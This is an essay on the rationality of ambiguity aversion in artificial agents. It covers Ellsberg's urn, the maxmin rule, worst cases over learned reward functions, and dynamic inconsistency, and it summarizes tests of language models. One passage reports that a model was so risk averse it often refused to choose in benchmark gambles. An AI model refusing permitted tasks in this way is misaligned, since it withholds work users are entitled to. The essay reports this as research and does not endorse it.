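# Is It Rational for an Artificial Agent to Be Averse to Ambiguity?

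## What ambiguity aversion is, and what it would mean for a machine

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds. A person who has it would rather bet on a fair coin than on either player in a match between two players she has never heard of. Economists and philosophers have argued about whether the preference is rational since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg published a set of simple bets that elicit it.

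The same argument applies to artificial agents, programs that choose actions to pursue a goal. Many of them learn the goal from examples or from people's ratings. Eventually such an agent meets a situation that its training did not cover, and its evidence does not settle what will happen or how good the result would be. It could act on a single best guess, or it could choose an action that would do tolerably well even if the worst of the remaining hypotheses were true. An ambiguity-averse agent typically does the latter.

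### Acts, odds and expected utility

The standard vocabulary, which Hill (2018) sets out in *Decision under Uncertainty*, is small. A state of the world settles everything relevant that the agent does not know. An act is an option described by the outcome it yields in each possible state. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

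E_P[u(f)] = sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

Here f is the act, f(s) is its outcome in state s, u is the utility and P is the probability distribution. In the standard (Bayesian) theory, a rational agent has a single P, which may be only a personal opinion, and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

The agent may have good grounds for its P or almost none. Risk is uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix those probabilities. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* quotes Ellsberg's description of ambiguity as depending on "the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information".

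Probability estimates can disagree even when data are plentiful. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, imagine a couple, both 70 and both smokers, who enter the same test readings into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The calculators are real, and their estimates of ten-year risk ranged from 25% to 53% for the husband and from 11% to 27% for the wife. A Bayesian would tell the couple to settle on one number each. Gilboa and Marinacci ask why anyone should base an important decision on a number chosen so arbitrarily.

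### The maxmin rule

Suppose a patient can have a well-studied operation, which cures 45% of people like him, or one of two untried drugs. Drug A cures everyone who carries a certain gene and nobody else, while Drug B cures everyone who lacks it. There is no test for the gene, and the evidence puts the chance that he carries it somewhere between 40% and 60%. A cure is worth 100 and no cure is worth 0.

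| Treatment | Carrier | Non-carrier | Expected utility if the chance is 40% | If the chance is 60% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Drug A | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Drug B | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

An agent with a single probability never chooses the operation here, because whatever that probability is, one of the drugs has an expected utility of at least 50. An ambiguity-averse agent may well choose the operation, because the operation's odds are known.

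The usual way to describe such an agent is to replace the single P with a set of priors C, a collection of probability distributions that philosophers also call a credal set. In the example C holds every distribution that gives the gene a chance between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then follows the maxmin rule: choose the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. In symbols, the value of an act f is

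V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

which is the last column of the table. The minimum falls at 0.4 for drug A and at 0.6 for drug B, so the agent is not simply a pessimist with one gloomy belief. It judges each act by the distribution that is worst for that act.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit the formula, for some utility and some set C, exactly when they meet five conditions. Three are routine: the agent can rank all acts without going in circles, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. The fourth is that mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order. The fifth, which makes the agent cautious, is that if it is indifferent between two acts, it ranks a mixture of them no lower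 than either. For example, a coin toss between drugs A and B gives both carriers and non-carriers an even chance of a cure, so it is worth 50, against 40 for each drug alone. A maxmin agent that could choose by coin toss would prefer the toss even to the operation.

What the rule recommends depends heavily on the size of C. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C allows every chance from 0 to 1, both drugs are worth 0, and the agent would choose an operation that works one time in a hundred over either of them. Hill discusses this objection for the equivalent bets on urns. He also reports a result that makes the objection harder to answer. If two agents have the same utilities, one is more averse to ambiguity than the other exactly when its set contains the other's. A wide set can therefore reflect limited evidence, a strong dislike of acting on limited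 evidence, or some of both, and we cannot tell which from the agent's choices.

The rule also does not always favor doing less. In *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt found that ambiguity aversion makes a decision maker more inclined to treat when the ambiguity is about the diagnosis.

### The same rule applied to rewards

In the medical example, the agent knew how much a cure was worth and didn't know only the odds. A machine that learns its goal may also not know how much an outcome is worth. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize the total of a number called the reward. When nobody can write down a formula for the reward, engineers often fit one to human feedback, for instance by showing people pairs of answers and recording which they prefer.

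Such feedback can leave a good deal open. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) works through a case in which the reward for an answer depends on how truthful it is and on how well it follows instructions:

reward = α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × instruction-following

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. If one answer is better on both counts, people prefer it whatever α is. Only pairs in which the two qualities pull apart carry information about α. When the qualities are uncorrelated, half of all pairs are like that. At a correlation of 0.9 the share is about one in seven, and the fitted α becomes noisy and sensitive to outliers. Were the two qualities to rise and fall together without exception, every α would fit the feedback equally well.

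Each of those values of α defines a reward extension, which takes a reward function fixed on familiar situations and extends it to unfamiliar ones. These extensions assign the same rewards on the training data but can differ sharply elsewhere. Suppose a user asks an assistant for an advertisement that contains a false claim. Writing it as asked scores 0 for truthfulness and 10 for following instructions. Refusing and explaining why scores 10 for truthfulness and 0 for following instructions. Writing the advertisement without the claim scores 4 on both. Suppose also that the only extensions not yet ruled out are those with α = 0.2 and α = 0.8.

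| Answer | Reward if α = 0.2 | Reward if α = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it as asked | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse and explain | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Leave the claim out | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that gives the two extensions equal weight values the answers at 5, 5 and 4 and takes one of the first two. A maxmin agent leaves the claim out. The two extensions are its candidate set, the set of reward extensions or world models over which an agent takes the worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that work on robust reinforcement learning has long used sets of possible reward functions, or of possible rules for how the world responds to actions, and looked for behavior that performs well even under the least favorable member.

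Formally, this is the maxmin rule again, with the correct extension as the unknown state and C containing every distribution over the extensions. The worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst extension. An agent that refuses to weight the extensions is therefore using the widest possible C, which looked extreme for the drugs. Its caution depends entirely on which extensions someone put on the list.

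Rewards also bring a difficulty that probabilities do not. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that in general no unique reward function fits a set of preferences best, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, though one does if the reward of some reference action is known. If we add 10 to every reward in the α = 0.2 column, no comparison between answers changes under either extension, and the agent that averages still ranks the answers as before. But the worst cases become 2, 8 and 4, so the maxmin agent now refuses. Someone therefore has to put learned rewards on a common scale before taking a worst case over them, for example by giving "no reply" a reward of 0 under every extension, and the feedback does not determine which scale to choose.

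### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

A risk-averse agent accepts less than the average payoff of a gamble in return for certainty, even when it knows the odds exactly. An agent can be risk-averse in this sense without being ambiguity-averse, or the reverse, though the two attitudes are easily confused. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses a broader sense of risk aversion that counts ambiguity aversion as one variety.

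Ann and Ben each hold a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Ann would sell hers for $40. She would also sell a ticket on either player in the match between strangers for $40, because she treats that match as a coin toss. She is risk averse and indifferent to ambiguity. Ben wants the full $50 for the coin ticket but would take $40 for a ticket on either player, because for all he knows that player's chance of winning is as low as 40%. He is risk neutral and averse to ambiguity. People vary in both attitudes, and Korem, Duek and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes*, cite earlier studies in which the two were not strongly correlated. In their own experiments, people who avoided hidden odds in choices about money tended to avoid them in choices about medical treatment as well.

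Tests of language models also need to distinguish risk aversion from ambiguity aversion. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a smaller sum for certain. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which they count as risk neutral. Every gamble had stated odds, so the results concern risk aversion like Ann's, not ambiguity aversion like Ben's. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested ambiguity by giving smaller models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in unstated proportions. Most models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. This is limited evidence of aversion, because an indifferent model that broke ties in favor of the stated odds would make the same choices. A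 price like Ben's would distinguish aversion from indifference.

### Two questions

The question of whether it is rational for an artificial agent to be averse to ambiguity can mean two things. One is whether the agent's choices are coherent by its own standards, so that it does not defeat its own aims. The other is whether a designer does well to build the agent that way. The answers may differ. A fuse is worth installing even though it has no coherent preferences, and a perfectly coherent agent may be too timid to be useful.

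The debate about coherence starts from Leonard Savage's axioms, above all his sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's bets put in doubt. Much of the debate concerns choices made over time. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Siniscalchi notes that under some ways of updating a set of priors, an agent's ranking of two acts can flip after it learns that an event has occurred. Critics fear that such an agent is open to a money pump, a sequence of choices in which it gives up something it could have kept for free and gains nothing in return.

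Regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the true environment, is a more useful measure for the designer. In the advertisement example, leaving the claim out has a regret of 4 whichever extension is correct. Each of the other answers has a regret of 0 if its extension is correct and 6 if it is not.

Someone chooses a machine's attitude to uncertainty or leaves it to training, whereas people seldom choose their own. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for that choice: an agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitudes, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitudes the developers set with good outcomes in mind. They write mainly about risk, but the same choice arises for ambiguity. Greater capability doesn't seem to determine an agent's attitude either. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most new models were close to risk neutral, but Claude Opus 5 was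 more risk averse, and Opus 5.5 was so risk averse that it often refused to choose.

A machine's choices can also be copied across many runs. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that people who rely on the same AI adviser will make similar decisions, and so the same mistakes. Insurers call the resulting exposure accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges it low or manageable for now but expects it to grow quickly as firms come to depend on a few model providers. If a thousand people each received the request for the false advertisement and independently guessed whether to write it or refuse, about half would be wrong, for a total regret of around 3,000. If a thousand copies of one agent all made the same guess, the total regret would be either 0 or 6,000. If the copies all left the claim out, it would be exactly 4,000.

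## Ellsberg's urn: the case for avoiding unknown odds

An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 10. The agent chooses between a bet on black and a bet on red. It then makes a separate choice between a bet that wins on black or yellow and a bet that wins on red or yellow.

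| Bet | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg posed this problem, with 90 balls, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He expected most people to bet on black rather than red, and on red or yellow rather than black or yellow, choosing the bet with known odds both times. Later experiments have generally confirmed this. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve write in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that studies commonly report 60–70% of people to be ambiguity-averse.

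### Why no single probability fits

Suppose the agent has a single probability for each color: b for black, r for red and y for yellow. It would rather win 10 than nothing, so it prefers whichever bet is more likely to win. If it prefers black to red, then

b > r

If it prefers red or yellow to black or yellow, then r + y > b + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives

r > b

They cannot both be true. The proof holds whatever the agent believes about the urn and however much more it values 10 than 0, so risk aversion cannot explain the choices. It does assume that both preferences are strict. An agent that thinks b = r = 1/3 is indifferent within each pair and could make the common choices by breaking ties that way.

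The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. In the yellow column of the table, the bets on black and on red both pay 0, and the two-color bets both pay 10. In the other columns, a bet on black pays the same as a bet on black or yellow, and a bet on red pays the same as a bet on red or yellow. The two choices therefore differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and that payoff is the same for both bets within each choice. Under the principle, an agent that prefers black to red must also prefer black or yellow to red or yellow, but most people switch colors between the two choices.

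The principle is easy to defend. If the ball is yellow, the agent's choice makes no difference. If it is not yellow, the agent faces the same question in both choices, whether to win 10 on black or on red. It is hard to see why a prize for yellow that it would get with either bet should change its answer.

However, the prize on yellow does change what the agent knows about its chances. Every ball that is not black is red or yellow, so adding yellow to the bet on red gives a 2/3 chance of winning, whatever the proportion of red to yellow. Adding yellow to the bet on black turns a known chance of 1/3 into an unknown one. The yellow prize hedges the bet on red against the unknown proportion, and the sure-thing principle does not allow for such hedging.

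### What the maxmin rule recommends

Let the set of priors contain every distribution with P(black) = 1/3 and P(red) from 0 to 2/3, and let the prize have a utility of 10.

| Bet | Least favorable contents | Chance of winning there | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | any | 1/3 | 10/3 |
| Red | no red balls | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 80 red balls | 1/3 | 10/3 |
| Red or yellow | any | 2/3 | 20/3 |

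The rule therefore gives both common choices, by margins of 10/3.

The set need not be this wide. If P(red) lies between 1/3 − d and 1/3 + d, the bet on red is worth 10/3 − 10d and the bet on black or yellow is worth 20/3 − 10d, while the other two values stay the same. Any d above zero produces Ellsberg's pattern, and d determines how much the agent would pay to avoid the unknown odds.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions for the maxmin rule allow this reversal. If a coin toss decides whether the agent holds a bet on red or a bet on yellow, the agent wins half the time when the ball is either color, which amounts to half of the red-or-yellow bet. A toss between black and yellow likewise amounts to half of the black-or-yellow bet. In standard expected utility theory, mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses their order, so an agent that prefers black to red must keep that order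 when a bet on yellow is mixed into both. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is a sure outcome, which a bet on yellow is not.

### The case for the choices

Ellsberg held that "many reasonable people" neither wish nor tend to follow Savage's axioms in such situations, and that their behavior is nonetheless "deliberate and orderly". If people understand an axiom and still do not want to obey it, perhaps rationality does not require them to.

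The usual reason for resisting it is that the agent has better evidence for one probability than for the other. The agent has been told how many black balls there are, which supports a probability of 1/3 for black. It assigns 1/3 to red only because it has no reason to favor red or yellow. An agent with a single prior gives both colors 1/3 and treats the two bets alike. A set of priors represents the difference in evidence by giving black exactly 1/3 and red a range from 0 to 2/3, and under the maxmin rule this difference affects the choice.

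Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, defends the choices without giving up the single prior. He shrinks the urn to three balls. With the colors changed to match the urn above, one ball is black, and the other two are both red, both yellow, or one of each. The agent considers these three cases equally likely. But it values its chance of winning, and each increase in that chance is worth less to it than the one before. For example, the value could be the square root of the chance.

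| Bet | Chance if both red | If one of each | If both yellow | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

This agent makes Ellsberg's choices while maximizing expected utility with a uniform prior. It does not violate the sure-thing principle, because Bradley counts the chance of winning as part of the outcome. Suppose both unknown balls are yellow and a yellow ball is drawn. If the agent bet on red, it loses a bet that had one chance in three, and if it bet on black, it loses a bet that it could never have won. The two bets therefore no longer have the same outcome when the ball is yellow.

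Bradley argues that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational has to give up either Savage's theory or a rule that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that a chance x of a prize is worth x times as much as the prize. He gives up the rule. His evidence comes partly from how people choose when they face losses. If each winning bet in the first table instead lost the agent 10, the maxmin rule would still favor the known odds, valuing a bet on black at −10/3 and a bet on red at −20/3. Yet several experiments have found that people facing losses prefer the unknown odds. A dislike of missing information can't easily explain this, since the same information is missing whether people face gains or losses. Bradley describes the data as fairly sparse, however.

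Bradley argues that Ellsberg's choices are permissible for an agent that cares about chances for their own sake. Reinforcement learning agents usually maximize expected reward, so they value twice the chance of a reward exactly twice as much. His defense would apply to such an agent only if someone gave it a different objective.

### The case against them

The simplest objection is that the agent does have a probability for red. Nothing in the description of the urn distinguishes red from yellow, so each should get a probability of 1/3. This is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. The four bets are then worth 10/3, 10/3, 20/3 and 20/3, and the agent has no reason to prefer either bet in either pair. Critics conclude that a strict preference for the known odds is a bias.

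A strict preference can also lower an agent's expected prize. Suppose the urn had 39 black balls and 81 red or yellow ones. If red and yellow are equally likely, a bet on red has an expected prize of 3.375 and a bet on black 3.25, so an agent that still bets on black gives up an eighth of a unit on average. With the widest set of priors, which led the maxmin patient to accept a nearly useless operation, the agent would bet on black even if only one ball in 120 were black, giving up almost 4.9 units on average.

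An agent with a single prior can still take account of the difference in evidence. It can treat every number of red balls from 0 to 80 as equally likely. Its probability of red is then 1/3, as for black, but the two probabilities respond differently to new evidence. If someone draws a red ball and puts it back, the probability that the next ball is red rises to about 0.45. The probability of black stays at 1/3 whatever colors are drawn. The quality of the evidence therefore affects how the agent learns, but on this view it has no further role in a bet on a single draw.

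Maxmin agents can also refuse good bets when they are offered separately. Suppose a ticket on red and a ticket on yellow each cost 3 and pay 10 if their color is drawn. A maxmin agent with the widest set values each ticket alone at 0, so it refuses either one. It would buy the pair for 6, because the pair pays 10 with probability 2/3. An agent with a single prior always finds at least one ticket worth buying alone, because r and y add up to 2/3, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. A defender can reply that wanting a hedge is not incoherent. Whether the agent can do badly when the offers arrive one after another is a separate question.

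The symmetry argument has its own weakness, since it depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose the agent learns that the yellow balls come in two shades, lemon and amber. If it now treats red, lemon and amber as equally likely, the probability of red falls from 1/3 to 2/9, although it has learned nothing about how many balls are red. Binmore and colleagues cite an axiom of John Milnor's that rules this out for an agent in complete ignorance, by requiring that adding a duplicate of an existing state not change the agent's choice. The maxmin value of the bet on red is 0 with or without the shades. The case for 1/3 is strong in Ellsberg's urn, because the two colors give an obvious way to divide the possibilities. The symmetry argument would be weaker for an agent whose hypotheses have no obvious division into equally likely cases.

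### How strong the preference is in people

Binmore and colleagues set out to measure how much people would give up to avoid unknown odds. They replaced the urn with decks of cards and varied the share of the known color. For each person, they looked for the share at which the person was indifferent between betting on the known color and betting on a particular unknown color, and the share at which the person was indifferent between the two-color bets. They used a sequence of three questions to place each share in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2. The two shares are equal for anyone who follows the sure-thing principle, and both are 1/3 if the person also treats the unknown colors alike. For an agent that applies the maxmin rule to every possible deck, they are 0 and 1/2.

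To avoid suspicion of cheating, the experimenters used a shuffling machine in front of the participants and had one participant turn over the winning card in a demonstration. Two of each person's 24 choices, picked at random, counted for real money.

About a third of the observations fell in the four cells, out of 64, that surround 1/3 on both measures, compared with about 6% if people had answered at random. The maxmin rule over every possible deck predicted very badly. In the best-fitting model, people started from an indifference point of about 0.31. They gave the answer it implied 90% of the time when that answer was the cautious one, and 80% of the time when it was not. The test was not decisive even about this modest tilt toward caution, since a model without it was rejected at the 10% significance level but not at the 5% level.

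Part of the difference from earlier studies may come from testing people on both one-color and two-color choices. If the experimenters had looked only at the one-color choices, between 53% and 73% of the observations would have counted as strongly ambiguity averse, depending on the version of the experiment. Many of the same people did not show this aversion in the two-color choices. People also answered differently when the experimenters described a winning bet as "black and white" instead of "not-red", although the participants had also changed from mainly American to mainly British.

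These averages may hide two kinds of people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalyzed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. People could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds, so the prices at which they did this showed how much they disliked ambiguity.

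Dembo and colleagues fitted a version of the maxmin rule that takes a weighted average of the worst case and the best case. A weight of one half on the worst case means ambiguity neutrality, and the best-fitting weights clustered just above one half. This model fit the choices of 43% of people better, while a model with a single uniform probability fit those of 45% better. People's choices were about as consistent as those of participants in a matching experiment with known odds. So the ambiguity-averse choices do not look like noise, but many people don't make them.

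### Avoiding ambiguity that can only help

In Ellsberg's problem, the unknown odds might be worse than the known ones. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) designed a bet in which the unknown odds cannot be worse, described in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, puts it back and draws again from the same urn. The participant wins $3 if the two balls are the same color.

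If p is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

which is exactly 1/2 for the known urn and at least 1/2 for the unknown one. With 60 red balls and 40 blue, for example, it is 0.52. A maxmin agent never prefers the known urn. If it thinks an even split is possible, it is indifferent, and otherwise it prefers the unknown urn. Bradley's agent would not prefer the known urn either, since the unknown one offers at least as good a chance whatever it contains.

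Jabarian and Lazarus recruited 880 people, representative of the US population in age and gender, and kept the 708 who passed checks for attention and consistency. They asked each person to price the bets, and repeated most of the questions to correct for careless answers. Participants priced the two-ball bet at an average of $1.10 on the known urn and $1.01 on the unknown urn, and 44.6% valued it more on the known urn. They priced a one-ball bet on the known urn at an average of $1.18, and 54.9% valued it above the two-ball bet on the unknown urn.

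People do not seem to undervalue the unknown urn because they fail to realize that an uneven urn helps them. The experimenters asked 179 participants to price two-ball bets on urns with 40 to 60, 60 to 100, or 95 to 100 red balls out of 100. Average prices rose from $0.99 to $1.32 to $2.08, and 147 participants never priced a more uneven urn below a less uneven one. These 147 still undervalued the unknown urn about as much as everyone else did. The experiment could not rule out that some people imagined the urn being refilled between draws, but even then they should have put the chance of winning at 1/2 or better.

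The preference may reflect aversion to complexity rather than to ambiguity. It correlated at 0.89 with aversion to the ordinary one-ball ambiguous urn, and at 0.95 with aversion to a one-ball bet on an urn filled by a known random process. The second urn isn't ambiguous, because a bet on either color wins exactly half the time, but working this out takes an extra step. Jabarian and Lazarus accept that the two aversions may be hard to separate.

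These results weaken the argument from what reasonable people do. The common choices in Ellsberg's urn looked like evidence for a rule that guards against the worst case. If people who make those choices also tend to avoid a bet whose worst case is no worse, they are probably not following that rule, and their number is little evidence that the rule is a good one. However, Ellsberg appealed to deliberate choices, and online answers with $3 at stake are not a fair test of those. The results also don't affect the argument that the evidence for red differs from the evidence for black, which never depended on how many people agree with it. Engineers should still be wary of copying the human preference into a machine, because people may avoid the two-ball bet because it is complicated, and a program that can do the arithmetic would then have no reason to avoid it.

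### Tests on language models

Language models have taken versions of Ellsberg's test, but the results so far are weak evidence on whether they are ambiguity averse. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the models chose the known urn almost unanimously, but they may have just been breaking a tie. Qwen3-4B's choice, at least, did not come from a general caution about gambles, because the model followed expected value almost exactly when the odds were known. The choice was also easy to shift. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn less often when the researchers altered its internal activations to induce sadness, but more often when they used a prompt describing sadness.

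In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave urn problems like Ellsberg's to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how closely their choices tracked expected utility as he varied the randomness of their output. His statistical model assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event, so he says it cannot test for ambiguity aversion. A better test would use Binmore and colleagues' method, with the total kept at 120 balls. For the one-color bets, the tester would lower the number of black balls until the language model switched from black to red. For the two-color bets, the tester would raise the number of black balls until the model switched from red or yellow to black or yellow. A model that treated red and yellow alike but disliked unknown odds would switch below 40 black balls in the one-color bets and above 40 in the two-color bets.

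*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), by Bini, Cong and colleagues, is the broadest study and covers twelve models, all now several generations old. The researchers asked each model sixteen classic questions, 100 times each. Six of the questions, including Ellsberg's, concerned preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions but more rational answers to questions about probability and evidence. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility moved its answers only modestly toward that standard.

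Those totals combine Ellsberg's question with others about losses and framing, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguity. Bini and colleagues conjecture that the human-like preferences come partly from training on human feedback. If so, a model could learn people's dislike of unknown odds, and perhaps their dislike of complicated bets, even if no designer chose either.

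## Trades spread over time: how an ambiguity-averse agent can lose money

In Ellsberg's problem, the agent places one bet and waits for the draw. In most decisions, an agent makes a plan, learns something, and then gets a chance to change its mind. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein added such a step to the urn problem and argued that an agent with the common preferences will then do things it ought to find embarrassing. They published the argument in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*.

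### A plan the agent does not keep

The urn again holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. After the draw, someone tells the agent whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent collects 10. If not, the agent bets on black or red, and a winning bet pays 10.

Before the announcement, the agent compares two plans. Planning to bet on red amounts to holding the red-or-yellow bet, which a maxmin agent with the widest set of priors values at 20/3. Planning to bet on black amounts to holding the black-or-yellow bet, which it values at 10/3. It therefore plans to bet on red.

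Whether it keeps to the plan depends on how it learns. The usual method is to update each prior in the set separately by Bayes' rule. If a prior gives red a probability of r, then after the announcement "not yellow" the probability of black is

P(black | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + r)

As r goes from 0 to 2/3, this goes from 1 down to 1/3. The probability of red goes from 0 up to 2/3.

| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Value before the announcement | Value after "not yellow" |
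|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 20/3 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 10/3 | 10/3 |

So the agent switches to black. The announcement removes the hedge that the prize on yellow provided, and the worst case for a bet on red becomes an urn with no red balls.

The agent can lose money if it does not foresee the switch. Suppose it can take a free black-or-yellow ticket or pay 1 to enter the two-stage game. It values the game, net of the fee, at 20/3 − 1, or about 5.7, because it expects to bet on red. It values the free ticket at only about 3.3, so it pays to enter the game.

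| | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ticket on black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What the agent planned to get | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| What it gets after switching | 9 | −1 | 9 |

The agent ends up with 1 less than the free ticket would have paid, whatever the color of the ball. Its choice was dominated, meaning that another option was better in every state. It would have made the same mistake at any fee below 10/3, a third of the prize.

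Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the problem does not depend on the maxmin rule or on this way of updating. Ellsberg's agent prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefers a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, both comparisons are between black and red. Fact-based updating compares acts only by their outcomes in the states still possible, so the agent must rank black and red the same way in both. If it prefers black, it abandons a plan to hold the red-or-yellow bet. If it prefers red, it abandons a plan to bet on black in the comparison where yellow pays nothing. If it is indifferent, it has no reason to keep to either plan.

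### Paying not to know

An agent with foresight avoids the dominated choice. It predicts that if it plays the game, it will switch to black and end up with a black-or-yellow bet minus the fee, so it takes the free ticket.

An agent with foresight behaves oddly in a different way, however. Suppose it can choose between the two two-color bets now, or wait until it has heard whether the ball is yellow. Neither option costs anything. If it chooses now, it takes red or yellow, worth 20/3. If it waits, it knows it will end up with black or yellow, worth 10/3. It therefore prefers not to hear the announcement and would pay up to 10/3 to avoid it.

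An agent with a single prior never does this. The result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, and Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, states it as the rule that such an agent never has reason to pay to avoid free evidence before a decision. The proof is short. Let e stand for a possible piece of evidence. Then

sum over e of P(e) × (max over f of E_P[u(f) | e]) ≥ max over f of E_P[u(f)]

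The left side is what the agent expects if it learns e and then picks the best act, and the right side is what it expects if it picks now. The left side cannot be smaller, because after learning e the agent could still pick the act it would have picked now.

This proof assumes that the agent will later judge acts by the same P, updated on e. An agent with a set of priors may judge an act by one prior before it learns e and by another afterwards. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* shows that Good's theorem fails for such agents under several plausible decision theories. The paper also favors theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that sometimes require the agent to avoid it. The maxmin rule with foresight does badly by that standard, since the agent in the urn example strictly prefers not to know. Molinari offers a partial defense by proving that agents with sets of priors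 still defer, in a weaker sense that he defines, to the opinions they would hold after learning.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the refusal absurd and compare the agent to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data. Ambiguity aversion was meant to describe caution where reliable information is lacking, so an ambiguity-averse agent should welcome information at least as much as any other. They borrow their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person who made it would not regret it after hearing an analysis of the decision that contained no new facts. They think an agent shown how the two-stage urn works would regret its preferences.

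Al-Najjar and Weinstein also consider the defense that the agent is protecting itself from its own later choice. People sometimes have good reason to limit their options. A player in a game may give up a move to change what an opponent does, and a smoker may flush away his cigarettes because he knows the craving will come back. But the agent at the urn has no opponent or craving, and would switch to black only because of how it has chosen to model its uncertainty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein see no reason for it to keep a model it has to guard against.

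### Siniscalchi's trade-off

Siniscalchi replied in the same issue of the journal with *Two out of three ain't bad*. He agreed that an agent without foresight is irrational, because it can end up with dominated choices, but he did not agree that refusing information is irrational.

His reply starts from a known result. Fact-based updating and dynamic consistency, taken together, are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle combined with Savage's rule for updating. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so nobody can have both properties and also allow every attitude to ambiguity. A theorist can keep any two of the three:

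| What the theorist gives up | What the agent does at the two-stage urn |
|---|---|
| Fact-based updating | Bets on red as planned, because the prize it would have won on yellow still counts |
| Dynamic consistency | Foresees the switch to black and pays not to hear the announcement |
| Full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity | Has a different set of priors, under which it never plans to bet on red |

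The last row describes an approach by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, which most applied work follows. They restrict the set of priors so that the agent will still want to follow its plans after it receives the information it is going to receive. For any two priors P and Q in the set, the set must also contain the distribution that takes the probability of each announcement from P and the probabilities after each announcement from Q.

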